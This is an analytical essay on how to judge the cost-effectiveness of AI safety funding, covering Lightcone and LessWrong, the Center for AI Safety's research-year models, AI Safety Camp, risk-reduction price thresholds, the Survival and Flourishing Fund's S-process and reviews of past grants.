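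Other errors could make the 1.33 ratio too high. Habryka didn't say whether his average gave large events more weight. If one event has an extra cost of $100,000 and its host would pay 1.2 times that, and another has an extra cost of $10,000 and its host would pay 2.8 times that, the average multiple is 2. But the hosts together would pay $148,000 and are charged $129,000, a ratio of 1.15. Habryka also applied the 1.33 to clients who hadn't negotiated in this way, and used it again for 2025 although he had expected to raise prices. If prices rose by 10% and the hosts' maximums stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 1.21.

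Even if Habryka's multiplier of 1.33 is correct, it isn't a donor's return, because the hosts have already paid for most of what they get. They receive about $1 million more in value than they pay, and donors cover the remaining $400,000 to $500,000 of the campus's costs, so each donated dollar gives the hosts at least two dollars' worth of benefit. This is higher than 1.33, but it is the return on keeping the whole campus open, and donations beyond the shortfall pay for something else.

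The value of the benefit also depends on how good the hosts' own work is. A rich organisation with a mediocre programme can be willing to pay more than a poor one with an excellent programme. A donor who thinks a dollar does less than about half as much good with the hosts as with her favourite charity should choose the charity. Willingness to pay can also understate the benefit, because hosts have little reason to pay for benefits that go to other people. For example, Chen thought of Manifest, a prediction market festival, while wandering around Lighthaven during someone else's meetup, and the price of that meetup can't have included the value of the idea.

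LessWrong doesn't charge its readers, so there are no prices from which to estimate how much they value it. Some readers donate, and one gave $3,000, reasoning that the forum would be roughly funded if all its users followed a similar policy. Most readers don't donate, but this is only weak evidence that they place little value on the forum, because they can read it without paying.

### Essays that might have appeared elsewhere

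In its usage figures, Lightcone treats more writing on LessWrong as good in itself. One of the critics who think the forum mostly displaces independent blogs called this misleading. The critic argued that if essays have only moved to LessWrong from places where more outsiders would have read them, the benefit to the community is minimal and the world is probably somewhat worse off. The critic also thought that the forum's weighted voting encourages groupthink, but was happy to recommend donations to Lighthaven, to which none of these objections apply.

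Habryka had answered part of this objection in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. He argued that most of the good alignment research on LessWrong was written only for LessWrong, and that an intelligent audience leads people to write things they otherwise wouldn't. His example was *What Failure Looks Like*, an influential essay that the researcher Paul Christiano published only on the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, although he had his own blog.

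An essay may have appeared only on LessWrong because the forum had replaced blogs, so its absence elsewhere doesn't show that it needed the forum. Christiano is a poor example because he already had somewhere else to put his essay. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gave better evidence in 2021. He said LessWrong had made him feel better about polishing and posting dialogues that had been private, though at least one of them was already on another website. For Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures team, the alternative to LessWrong was an academic journal rather than a blog. He said a philosophy paper on the same topics took him ten times as long to write and then years to publish.

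How much displacement matters depends on two numbers. Let d be the share of LessWrong's essays that would have appeared elsewhere, and r the number of useful readers they would have had there for each one they have on LessWrong. The forum's real contribution to readership, as a share of what its statistics show, is then:

1 − d × r

If 80% of the essays would have appeared elsewhere and reached half as many readers, LessWrong deserves credit for 60% of its readership. If they would have reached just as many, it deserves credit for 20%. If the critic is right that good blogs reach more people, and the essays would have reached 1.5 times as many readers (r = 1.5), the result is −20%, which means the forum has reduced the number of people who read its authors.

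Nobody has measured d or r, but Inkhaven offers an easy way to start measuring d. Its residents published every day for a month, mostly on public sites that date their posts, so anyone could count each resident's posts on LessWrong and elsewhere for the three months before and after. If they wrote less than usual in December and January, some of November's 212 posts would have been written later anyway. Habryka's figures can't show this because they stop at the end of November and cover only one website.

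## Models that estimate research gained or risk reduced

In a count of new researchers, a professor who turns to AI safety this year has the same value as a schoolchild who may finish a doctorate in 2036. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and runs courses and competitions, commissioned models that try to quantify such differences. Its *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives the results for people who already work in machine learning, and a companion analysis covers students.

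The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time research done now by a machine learning scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity. The research has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems hard to fool.

### The formula

The model follows each participant for 60 years:

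QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫ from 0 to 60 of (h × r × p × d × q) dt

- **s** is "scientist-equivalence". It combines the chance that the participant ends up in each kind of research job with the value of an hour's work in that job. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1.
- **a** is ability, with 1 for the average machine-learning researcher.
- **h** is the share of a full working year that the person spends on research.
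- **r** is the relevance of the topic. Adversarial robustness counts as 1, and a topic that the center considers of little relevance to safety counts as 0. "Trojans", hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI system, count as 10.
- **p** is productivity compared with the person's peak.
- **d** is a discount for time. Research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so work done t years from now has a weight of 0.8 to the power t.
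- **q** is the chance that the person still works in AI.

The benefit of a programme is the participants' total with the programme minus their total without it.

The modellers begin with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, and those who do start research in two years and continue for 58 years. The programme moves their research from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness, and all the other factors are 1. Each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the ten add 11.6, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

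They then put in more realistic values one group at a time. For a $50,000 scheme of research stipends for undergraduates, enough for about 24 students, the estimate changed like this:

| Inputs added | QARYs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 28 | |
| Chances of research jobs, and the value of each job | 130 | × 4.6 |
| Ability and relevance | 900 | × 6.9 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and the discount for time | 17 | ÷ 53 |

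Dividing 17 QARYs by $0.05 million gives 340 QARYs per million dollars. The second row works out at about 0.09 scientist-equivalents per student. That could mean a 9% chance of becoming a scientist or a 0.9% chance of becoming a professor, because a professor counts ten times as much. The students' ability is close to 1, so relevance accounts for nearly all of the change in the third row. Most of the fall in the last row comes from discounting future research at 20% a year, which makes a 58-year career that starts in two years worth less than three years of research done today.

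### A table with a 6,000-fold range

The modellers compared the programmes with two hypothetical baselines. In one, a donor pays an exceptional scientist to work on trojans for a year instead of on something irrelevant. In the other, the donor pays a PhD student to do the same for five years.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for school pupils, with a scholarship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
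| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
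| Hypothetical: the same workshop with smaller prizes | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Hypothetical: a competition on AI systems that avoid power | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, is estimated to be about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. In Open Philanthropy's survey, the highest-scoring influence had only about 40 times as many points as the lowest.

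Nearly all of the 6,000-fold gap comes from the cost per person. The published totals imply about 112 places on the Atlas Fellowship, at $80,000 each, and about 300 guests at the social, at $17 each. The estimated gain in research per person is almost the same, at 0.4 QARYs for a pupil who spent ten days on the fellowship and 0.5 QARYs for a guest at the social. The modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as a guest.

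This is somewhat plausible because many of the guests were professors, whose hours count ten times as much as a scientist's and who could act on what they heard the next day. The pupils wouldn't do research for years, so discounting removes most of its value. But the 0.5 depends on how much the social changed what guests worked on, which nobody measured. A reader who went through the code found that the average relevance of guests' research rises by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257. The reader thought this came from assuming that 103 guests each shifted by 0.2, averaged over 400 guests. Elsewhere the code had an average of about 312 guests, so one of the two totals was probably wrong. Correcting either would raise the social's score by 28%. If only ten guests had shifted, the score would fall by 90%.

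The table shows average cost-effectiveness, but the hypothetical workshop also allows a rough estimate of marginal cost-effectiveness. Cutting its prizes by $75,000 would lose 110 QARYs, so the last $75,000 bought about 1,500 QARYs per million dollars, less than half the workshop's average. The social would probably be even harder to expand because, as the modellers pointed out, socials scale much less well than workshops or competitions. The modellers didn't conclude that a funder should drop the lower-scoring programmes.

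### How much is guesswork

The budgets and, roughly, the numbers of participants reflect programmes that had recently run. The other inputs came from the center's own staff and from surveys of people who run such programmes. The Center for AI Safety's public spreadsheet, *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models*, defines the inputs and has a separate tab for the most contentious ones. The modellers said that people had supplied most of these inputs after "a short moment of thought", and that the team had then adjusted them to be consistent with each other. Atlas came last even though the team tried to err on the side of optimism with its inputs, which its organisers were too busy to check.

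Relevance can change the results more than any other input. The modellers thought that two plausible views about which topics matter could produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Compared with the Trojan Detection Challenge, the hypothetical competition in the table has $15,000 less in prizes and a topic that the staff rated ten times as relevant, and it scores 25 times as high. Someone who thinks trojans matter more would reverse the order. The modellers also relied on organisers' beliefs about how far participants had changed topics. They admitted that this method wasn't robust, and recommended that future evaluators compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

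The discount for time matters most when a donor compares students with professionals. At a discount rate of 20% a year, six years of research done eight years from now are worth as much as one year today. The modellers argued that new research fields often grow exponentially, so people who join early have much more influence on them. But someone might think the best safety work has to wait for more advanced AI systems. If research gained 20% a year in value instead of losing it, a student's work eight years from now would be worth about 25 times as much as in the model. At very low discount rates, the undergraduate stipends rank as the best programme.

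In another test, the team changed less contentious inputs, such as wages and graduates' job prospects, by factors of about 1.3 to 3. The results for the student programmes were "surprisingly stable", but the team did not change relevance or the discount in this test.

### Objections to the baselines

Several readers couldn't see how one year of one scientist's work could be worth 84 years of research. A member of the team explained that the scientist in the baseline has ten times the average ability and works on a topic with ten times the relevance, which makes 100. Discounting the work done later in the year, and allowing for productivity slightly below the peak, brings this down to 84. For the PhD student, the rough calculation was:

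100 × 0.5 for productivity × 0.1 for being a student × 5 years × 0.5 for the discount = 12.5

More exact inputs give 8.7. One reason given in another reply for counting a student's hour as a tenth of a scientist's was that the average scientist probably has over ten times as many citations. This difference is weak evidence about the value of an hour's work, since citations accumulate with age.

Readers also asked where the ability figures came from, such as 1.1 for Atlas's pupils and 0.9 for students on the summer course. One found every ability set to 1 in the parameter files and asked where the baselines' tenfold advantage in ability was. Neither question seems to have received a public answer. The tenfold advantage affects the comparison between training people and paying researchers directly. If the scientist had average ability, the baseline would fall from 170 QARYs per million dollars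 to 17, below even the summer course's 19.

The team doesn't seem to have published a second version of the models. Their code was public, and the team invited people who disagreed to publish their own models. Another reader later asked whether the results had changed which programmes the center ran, or whether it still used the approach, but apparently got no answer. By the time the results came out, the center had already replaced the summer course with another course that it expected to be more cost-effective.

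### Converting AI Safety Camp's results

A reader of Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp pointed Holton, who had led it, to the models. Holton tried a quick conversion, using $30,000 per new researcher, the top of Arb's main range, and guessing that each one would do ten quality-adjusted years of research:

10 QARYs ÷ $30,000 = 333 QARYs per $1 million

This matches the table's figure of 340 for undergraduate stipends. Holton thought it was similar to the model's estimate for MLSS, the summer course, but it is more than 17 times as high as the MLSS score of 19.

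The reader replied that 333 was much too optimistic. At a 20% discount, even an endless career starting today is worth only five years of present research, so a discounted ten was impossible. The model also gives an engineer a tenth of a scientist's value. Holton agreed to recalculate. Ten years of work shrink to about 4.5 after discounting, and Holton assumed that half of the recruits would become scientists and gave no value to the others:

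333 × 0.45 ÷ 2 ≈ 75 QARYs per $1 million

If the recruits need three years before they start, this falls to about 38. It rises to about 95 at $12,000 per researcher, the bottom of Arb's range.

The camp therefore seems to do two to five times as well as the summer course, but the two calculations still don't count the same factors. Holton's version leaves out the relevance of the work, and in the center's model, ability and relevance together multiplied the student programmes' scores by four to nine. Holton's version also leaves out people who later quit AI and the lower productivity of beginners. Including either would reduce the camp's score. Given these differences, I wouldn't rank the camp against anything within a factor of ten of it.

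### What a hundredth of a percentage point is worth

QARYs can't show whether a programme is worth funding at all, because that depends on how much a year of research reduces the risk. The modellers considered estimating risk directly but decided that this required overly strong assumptions. QARYs also give no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so they can't be used to compare a research workshop with the training for arms-control negotiators that Founders Pledge funded.

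Donors who do try to estimate risk usually ask what it costs to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.99%. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021) proposed the following rules for a large funder in effective altruism:

| Estimated cost of a 0.01-point reduction | What the funder should do |
|---|---|
| About $100 million | Fund it, if the estimate is robust |
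| About $300 million | Lean towards funding it if the chance won't last; otherwise do more research first |
| About $1 billion | Lean against funding it now, but pay for research and small-scale starts |
| Well over $10 billion | Don't fund it |

These are prices a funder should be willing to pay, and they don't show that anyone can buy a reduction for $100 million. The author worked out the first figure from the price implied by a project that people had gone from rejecting to supporting within a few years. The author wouldn't name the project. A friend instead divided all the money in effective altruism by the remaining risk, then adjusted for the difference between average and marginal projects. With invented figures of $50 billion and a remaining risk of one in six, each hundredth of a percentage point of risk would get $30 million before the adjustment. The friend's result was slightly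 lower than the author's, and a grantmaker gave similar numbers in conversation.

In September 2022 the author added a warning that the figures from $100 million to $1 billion were "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust". The author saw more reasons to raise them than to lower them, and worried that later writers would base large decisions on them. Agreement among a few acquaintances with similar views is weak evidence, especially when they all start from what the same few funders were already doing.

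Governments have paid much more. Surveys to find dangerous asteroids cost roughly $100 million and, on a generous estimate, reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, which comes to $10 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point.

An estimate can also go badly wrong if it is unclear which spending it includes. In one analysis of efforts to improve powerful institutions, a reader found that spending $100 million a year for ten years seemed to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, or $10 million per hundredth of a point. Elsewhere in the analysis, the spending seemed to be $100 million a year for each of ten institutions for a century, which would make the cost $1 billion per hundredth of a point, 100 times as much.

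At the scientist baseline's cost of $500,000 a year, $100 million pays for 200 exceptional scientists for one year. A donor who accepts the $100 million threshold should fund them only if she believes their year of work would cut existential risk by at least 0.01 points. Undergraduate stipends produce twice as many QARYs per dollar, so each QARY would need to reduce risk by only half as much. This assumes the stipend scheme could grow from $50,000 to $100 million without losing quality, which it couldn't.

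### A calculator for one career

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published a calculator that goes all the way from a career to lives saved. The student was choosing between AI safety and starting a company in order to give the profits away, and used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations and the search for sources. These are the main default inputs:

| Input | Default | Basis |
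|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Between the 0.38% that skilled forecasters gave for extinction by 2100 in a large tournament and the 3% that experts gave |
| Fall in that risk for each doubling of total research | 5% | The low end of a suggestion in an online comment |
| The student's own research | 1.7 years, adjusted for quality, out of about 15,000 for the field | A career that ends around 2033, when much more capable AI might arrive, and data on Norwegian academics' output |
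| Chance that nobody equally good would fill the job | 30% | Judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth rates, and a 2% chance per generation of extinction from other causes |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities | $4,000 | GiveWell |

With these inputs, the career saves the equivalent of 3,400 lives, which would cost $13.6 million to save at $4,000 each. The calculator then reduces the value of a gift to GiveWell's charities by about a quarter, because advanced AI might soon solve the problems they work on or kill the people they save. To match the career, the student would have to give $18.4 million, or $5.1 million a year for 3.6 years.

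The answer changes in proportion to the chance of a catastrophe and to the chance that nobody else would fill the job. Varying only those two gives these yearly donations:

| Chance of a catastrophe | 10% chance that nobody else fills the job | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $0.9 million | $2.6 million | $5.2 million |
| 0.75% | $1.7 million | $5.1 million | $10.2 million |
| 3% | $6.8 million | $20.4 million | $40.8 million |

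The highest figure is 47 times the lowest, and a reasonable person could hold any of these views.

The effect of research on risk is even less certain. The student found no measurement of it and doubted that anyone could determine it at present. If current research is useless for future AI systems, every figure in the table is zero. Lowering the 5% to 3% reportedly reduces the yearly donation to $1 million. A proportional change would reduce it only to about $3 million, so either the calculator uses this input in a more complicated way or one of the figures is wrong.

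The yearly donation also depends heavily on the assumed size of the future population. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today would cut the donation to less than half a million dollars.

The calculator doesn't cover infrastructure, but its results imply a price for it. If one career saves 3,400 lives out of 90 billion, it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 0.000004 percentage points, so reducing the risk by 0.01 points would take roughly 2,650 careers. At AI Safety Camp's price of $30,000 per new researcher, recruiting them would cost $80 million, which is below the $100 million threshold. Paying them as well, at the $80,000 a year that Arb estimated for a researcher's funding, raises the total to about $840 million, close to the level at which *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* leans against funding. Both totals double if only permanent catastrophes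 count, because the calculator treats half of catastrophes as recoverable. Whether a recruiting programme looks cost-effective can therefore depend on whether the evaluator includes the recruits' salaries.

Several commenters thought GiveWell was the wrong comparison for someone who already cares about existential risk, since that person would otherwise donate to AI safety. The student had chosen GiveWell to persuade friends who support global health charities and doubt that AI is dangerous. The calculator also leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm.

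### Infrastructure as a multiplier

An evaluator can estimate how much infrastructure improves everyone else's work, without estimating its effect on careers. Habryka's 2025 appeal for Lightcone quotes a donor who did this with made-up numbers. The donor assumed that there are ten kinds of AI safety work, that an average one produces one unit of good, and that Lightcone makes each of them 20% better. A donation to Lightcone is then worth two units. The donor assumed that well-directed policy work produces five units, and so would rather fund a good policy group.

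The example appears to come from *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* reviewed 28 organisations and listed Lightcone, behind five first choices, among those to support if there were more money. It added that Lightcone would be more attractive to someone very uncertain about which work was best, and the example's numbers show why. Suppose one of the ten kinds of work is worth five units and the other nine are worth one each, but a donor can't tell which is which. Picking one at random gives her an expected (5 + 9) ÷ 10 = 1.4 units, while Lightcone improves all ten and adds 20% of 14, or 2.8 units.

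Neither version includes a price. Lightcone's two units are worse than the policy group's five only if both cost the same, so the example assumes that improving all ten kinds of work costs as much as doing one of them. With costs included, the value of a dollar for infrastructure, compared with a dollar for average direct work, is:

multiplier = g × F ÷ C

Here g is the improvement, F is the yearly spending on the work that gets better, and C is the yearly cost of the infrastructure. In the donor's example, F is ten times C, so the multiplier is 0.2 × 10 = 2.

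If the field spends $200 million a year, the example would put Lightcone's budget at $20 million, but Lightcone estimated that it needed about $2 million from donors for 2026. At that cost, making the field 20% better gives a multiplier of 20, four times that of the policy work. Lightcone would match the policy work if it made the field 5% better, and average direct work if it made the field 1% better.

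This makes infrastructure look very good, because a small organisation needs only a tiny effect on a large field. But the argument then depends on whether g is 1% or 0.1%, and no study in this field comes close to detecting such a difference. The formula also assumes that the infrastructure helps good and bad projects equally. A forum that mostly improved the weaker work would have a lower multiplier than the formula gives.

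The next donation may do much less than the average. Suppose that at $2 million Lightcone makes the $200 million field 5% better, and that another $1 million would raise this to 5.5%. That increase is worth $1 million of average direct work, so the additional money has a multiplier of 1, while the average across all $3 million is about 3.7. A donor who shares the quoted donor's view of policy work should then help Lightcone reach $2 million and give the next million to the policy group.

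## The judgement of grantmakers and the tools that combine it

No survey or model can establish whether Lightcone improves AI safety work by 1% or by 0.1%, so somebody has to guess. Most infrastructure grants rest on such guesses by people who know the field. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers chose 21 grants in the April 2019 round through a mixture of independent votes and discussion (*April 2019*, 2019).

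The S-process (the S stands for "simulation") is a more elaborate way to combine opinions. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

### From opinions to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its evaluators "recommenders". For each application, a recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do and how that value declines as the applicant gets more money. Software then allocates a little of one recommender's share where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good, then does the same for the next recommender, and so on until the money runs out. The recommenders discuss the results over several meetings, voting on which topics to take first, and can change their numbers until the last meeting ends.

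In an example with invented numbers, Ana and Ben each direct $200,000 in steps of $100,000, and the applicants are a forum and a fellowship.

| Value of each $100,000 the applicant gets | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the forum | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana on the fellowship | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben on the forum | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben on the fellowship | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

1. Ana goes first and funds the forum, because 10 is more than 8.
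2. The forum now has $100,000, so Ben compares its second step (7) with the fellowship's first (4) and also funds the forum.
3. Ana compares the forum's third step (3) with the fellowship's first (8) and funds the fellowship.
4. Ben compares the forum's third step (5) with the fellowship's second (3) and funds the forum.

The forum gets $300,000 and the fellowship $100,000, which is how Ben would have divided the whole $400,000 by himself. Ana would prefer an even split and can get it by lying. If she says the forum's first $100,000 is worth only 7, both her steps go to the fellowship and Ben pays for the forum.

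Partly to discourage this, the funder decides last. Habryka told Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that funders should look at the recommenders' reasoning and check whether anyone is gaming the system. Funders choose how much to rely on each recommender, and can see what another million dollars would pay for before committing it. In the example, if Ana is honest, the next $100,000 would go to the fellowship no matter who directed the money, and the funder can decide whether that is worth paying for. Seeing these marginal values is an advantage over surveys and follow-up studies, which mostly report averages, but the values are only the recommenders' opinions.

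### Twelve recommenders in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists what each group of recommenders gave. The main track had six recommenders, and the freedom and fairness tracks had three each. The software also simulated an extra recommender by averaging everyone's values.

| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
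|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI Safety Camp | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

The groups may disagree less than these amounts suggest, because the amounts aren't ratings. Once the main track had given Lightcone over a million dollars, a recommender in the freedom track could think highly of it and still prefer to give the next dollar to another organization. Two of the six people in the main track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so they could hardly recommend money for it. The recommenders' value curves would show how much they disagreed, but the announcement gives only the amounts.

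The funder's view of the recommenders also matters a great deal. The fund had expected the freedom and fairness tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each, but the three people in the freedom track directed $14 million and the three in the fairness track directed $1.8 million. Tallinn's weights probably explain much of that difference.

### Did it double the value of the grants?

In his 2024 appeal, Habryka estimated that the S-process had distributed over $100 million in five years. His best guess was that it had roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness of that money, and he was more confident that the gain was at least 20% to 30%. Even a 20% gain would be worth $20 million in extra grants, more than six times what Lightcone spent in 2025 net of revenue. But Habryka was judging a system he had helped build, and the size of the gain depends on what Tallinn would otherwise have done with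 the money.

One check would cost very little. The fund has the recommenders' numbers, so it could calculate which grants a simpler rule would have made, such as letting each recommender spend an equal share alone. Suppose the S-process moved a share m of the money to different grants, and this money would otherwise have gone to average ones. To raise the total value by a fraction g, the grants it moved the money to must be better than average by this factor:

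1 + g ÷ m

| Share of the money moved | Factor needed for a 25% gain | Factor needed to double the value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 11 |
| 25% | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |

If the two methods agreed on 90% of the money, a doubling would be hard to believe. If they agreed on half, outside reviewers could rate the grants that differed, without knowing which method had chosen each one. The fund could also test the value of the meetings by comparing the recommenders' numbers before and after they talked. Neither test would show how the S-process compares with hiring a good grantmaker, which Tallinn might have done instead.

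Habryka has since become more critical of how the fund uses the tool. He told Chen that every recommender has to read every application, including those outside their expertise, and that the application process is needlessly confusing. He also thinks the fund has become too risk-averse. He wants to start a competing system with quarterly rounds, beginning with about $10 million, so he has an interest in these criticisms too. But if he is right about these flaws, they would have reduced the gain he claimed.

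### How early grantees did

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked how early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund had turned out. He chose two rounds that were at least two years old, from a period when Habryka helped run the fund. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and rated the other 23, mostly from quick searches of public information.

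| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. His table implies a higher rate, since 48% of the grants, with 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If every grant he couldn't find out about also succeeded, the figures would be 74% and 76%. That assumption is optimistic but not absurd, because when he followed up on some grantees with little online presence, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

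Sempere found the result a little disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. If one grant in ten is expected to do extraordinary good, a fund can choose well even if the other nine fail. The ratings also compare each grant with what was expected of it, and those expectations were a matter of judgement. Sempere rated a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected, relying largely on its organiser, who said the money had kept the centre open until it could support itself.

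The ratings also do not measure effects on existential risk. Robert Miles's videos went from about 20,000 views each to an average of 107,000 after his $39,000 grant, which Sempere counted as better than expected. Sempere added that the real test was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was still uncertain.

Sempere didn't look at rejected applicants, so the review can't show whether the managers chose better than chance. He noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were much more successful. A later review could test whether funding every applicant with such a track record would have worked as well, in which case the managers' judgement added little.

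### Six researchers value nine grants

One evaluator's ratings don't tell us whether another would agree. For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers, including Gavin Leech of Arb Research, to compare the nine AI safety grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. For each grant, they were to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the amount of good it had actually done, compared with no grant.

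They first did this in two ways. They compared pairs of grants in an app, and then compared the grants within each category to a reference grant, and the reference grants to a year of work by the researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and guessed again. Each person spent about two to three hours in total.

Sempere was surprised by how often the same person's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. This happened in 9 of 25 cases for the first five grants on his list, and two of the five researchers who used both methods accounted for eight of the nine. As in Open Philanthropy's survey, asking the question differently could change the answer a lot.

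Many of the researchers thought that one grant had done most of the good. One of them gave 71% of the total value to a grant of about $430,000 for research on the politics of AI at Oxford, which was roughly a tenth of the money. After the discussion, and with all nine grants adding up to about 100, the researchers' ranges for the Oxford grant were:

| Researcher | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
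| 2 | 48 | 90 |
| 3 | −16 | 54 |
| 4 | 41 | 124 |
| 5 (80% sure instead of 90%) | 23 | 233 |
| 6 | 20 | 180 |

These ranges all overlap only between 48 and 54, and the first researcher's is so wide that it would overlap with almost any positive answer. Sempere thought the overlap meant that they were mostly in agreement, but the third researcher thought the grant might have done harm, while the second was nearly certain that it had done at least half of all the good.

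Even this agreement may not mean much. The researchers were friends and colleagues whose judgement Sempere trusted, and an hour of discussion may have spread knowledge or simply led them to defer to each other. He suggested asking a separate group, which would help to show which had happened.

If value is so concentrated, Habryka's guess of a doubling is less far-fetched, because the S-process would only have to find one more outstanding grant. The guess would also be much harder to test, since the result would depend on whether the reviewers were right about that one grant.

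Sempere also tried a different approach for the Oxford researchers' organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. He multiplied a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would come from Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it if so, and a 5-point increase, from 50% to 55%, in the chance that this would go well. He reported that the centre reduced existential risk by 0.081 percentage points. The correct product is 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.16 points, and he seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the numbers with ranges, he reported 0.52 points, but the average from those ranges is about 0.05, so he probably misplaced a decimal point.

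Sempere argued that explicit estimates like this are easier to check than direct comparisons. These mistakes support his point, because anyone can find them with a calculator, while a judgement like "71 out of 100" comes with no calculation to check. The most important input, the increase from 50% to 55%, is still a guess. Sempere based it mainly on the later career of the centre's founder, Allan Dafoe, who had gone on to a senior job at DeepMind.

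Quick judgements at least take little time. The experiment took 20 to 40 hours of everyone's time, and Sempere estimated that the equivalent of half to two full-time staff could evaluate every grant in effective altruism this way. For important decisions, he recommended the slower method of modelling how a grant leads to a result.

### Paying for results afterwards

Funders can also judge a project's worth after seeing what it achieves. In retroactive funding, investors pay for a project at the start, and a funder buys the results from them if the project succeeds.

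Suppose a project needs $10,000 and has a one in five chance of a result that a funder would later pay $100,000 for. Investors can expect $20,000 on average, so they should fund it. If they know the organiser is unreliable and put the chance at one in 20, they can expect only $5,000 and should refuse. The investors bear the risk of a bad prediction, and the funder only has to judge what happened. *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* described a $20,000 trial of such a market for forecasting projects.

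The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar with "speculation grants", which get money to charities without making them wait for the next round. Its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* describes giving about 20 volunteers a combined budget of about $4 million in 2022. Each volunteer's budget rises or falls depending on how the S-process later values their grants. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 volunteers now have about $20 million, and applicants need a speculation grant to be sure of consideration in the main round.

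This rewards the volunteers for predicting what the recommenders will think, which may differ from what the grants achieve. If the recommenders overrate a certain kind of project, the volunteers do best by overrating it too. Any retroactive buyer of work on existential risk has the same difficulty. At the time of sale, the buyer may know which papers a research group published and where its staff went, but not whether a catastrophe has become less likely.

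Investors also have little reason to avoid projects that could do harm. If a project has an even chance of doing $100,000 of good or $300,000 of harm, the expected result is a loss of $100,000. But the investors can expect a payment of $50,000, because nobody charges them for the harm.

### Friends, users and other donors

The fund is strict about conflicts of interest. In his 2025 appeal, Habryka wrote that about half of its recommenders have historically had to recuse themselves on Lightcone, because he and his colleagues are friends with many of the people who tend to be chosen. A recusal can shrink a grant even when nobody's opinion of the applicant has changed. If Ben in the earlier example can't recommend the forum and all his money goes to the fellowship, the forum gets $100,000 instead of $300,000.

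Recusing evaluators who have conflicts of interest reduces bias, but it also loses their knowledge of the work. Most people who know LessWrong well enough to judge it use it themselves. Habryka doubts that grantmaking should be a full-time profession, because grantmakers lose touch with the work they are judging. But a funder who relies on part-time grantmakers instead will end up with evaluators who apply for grants themselves or work with people who do.

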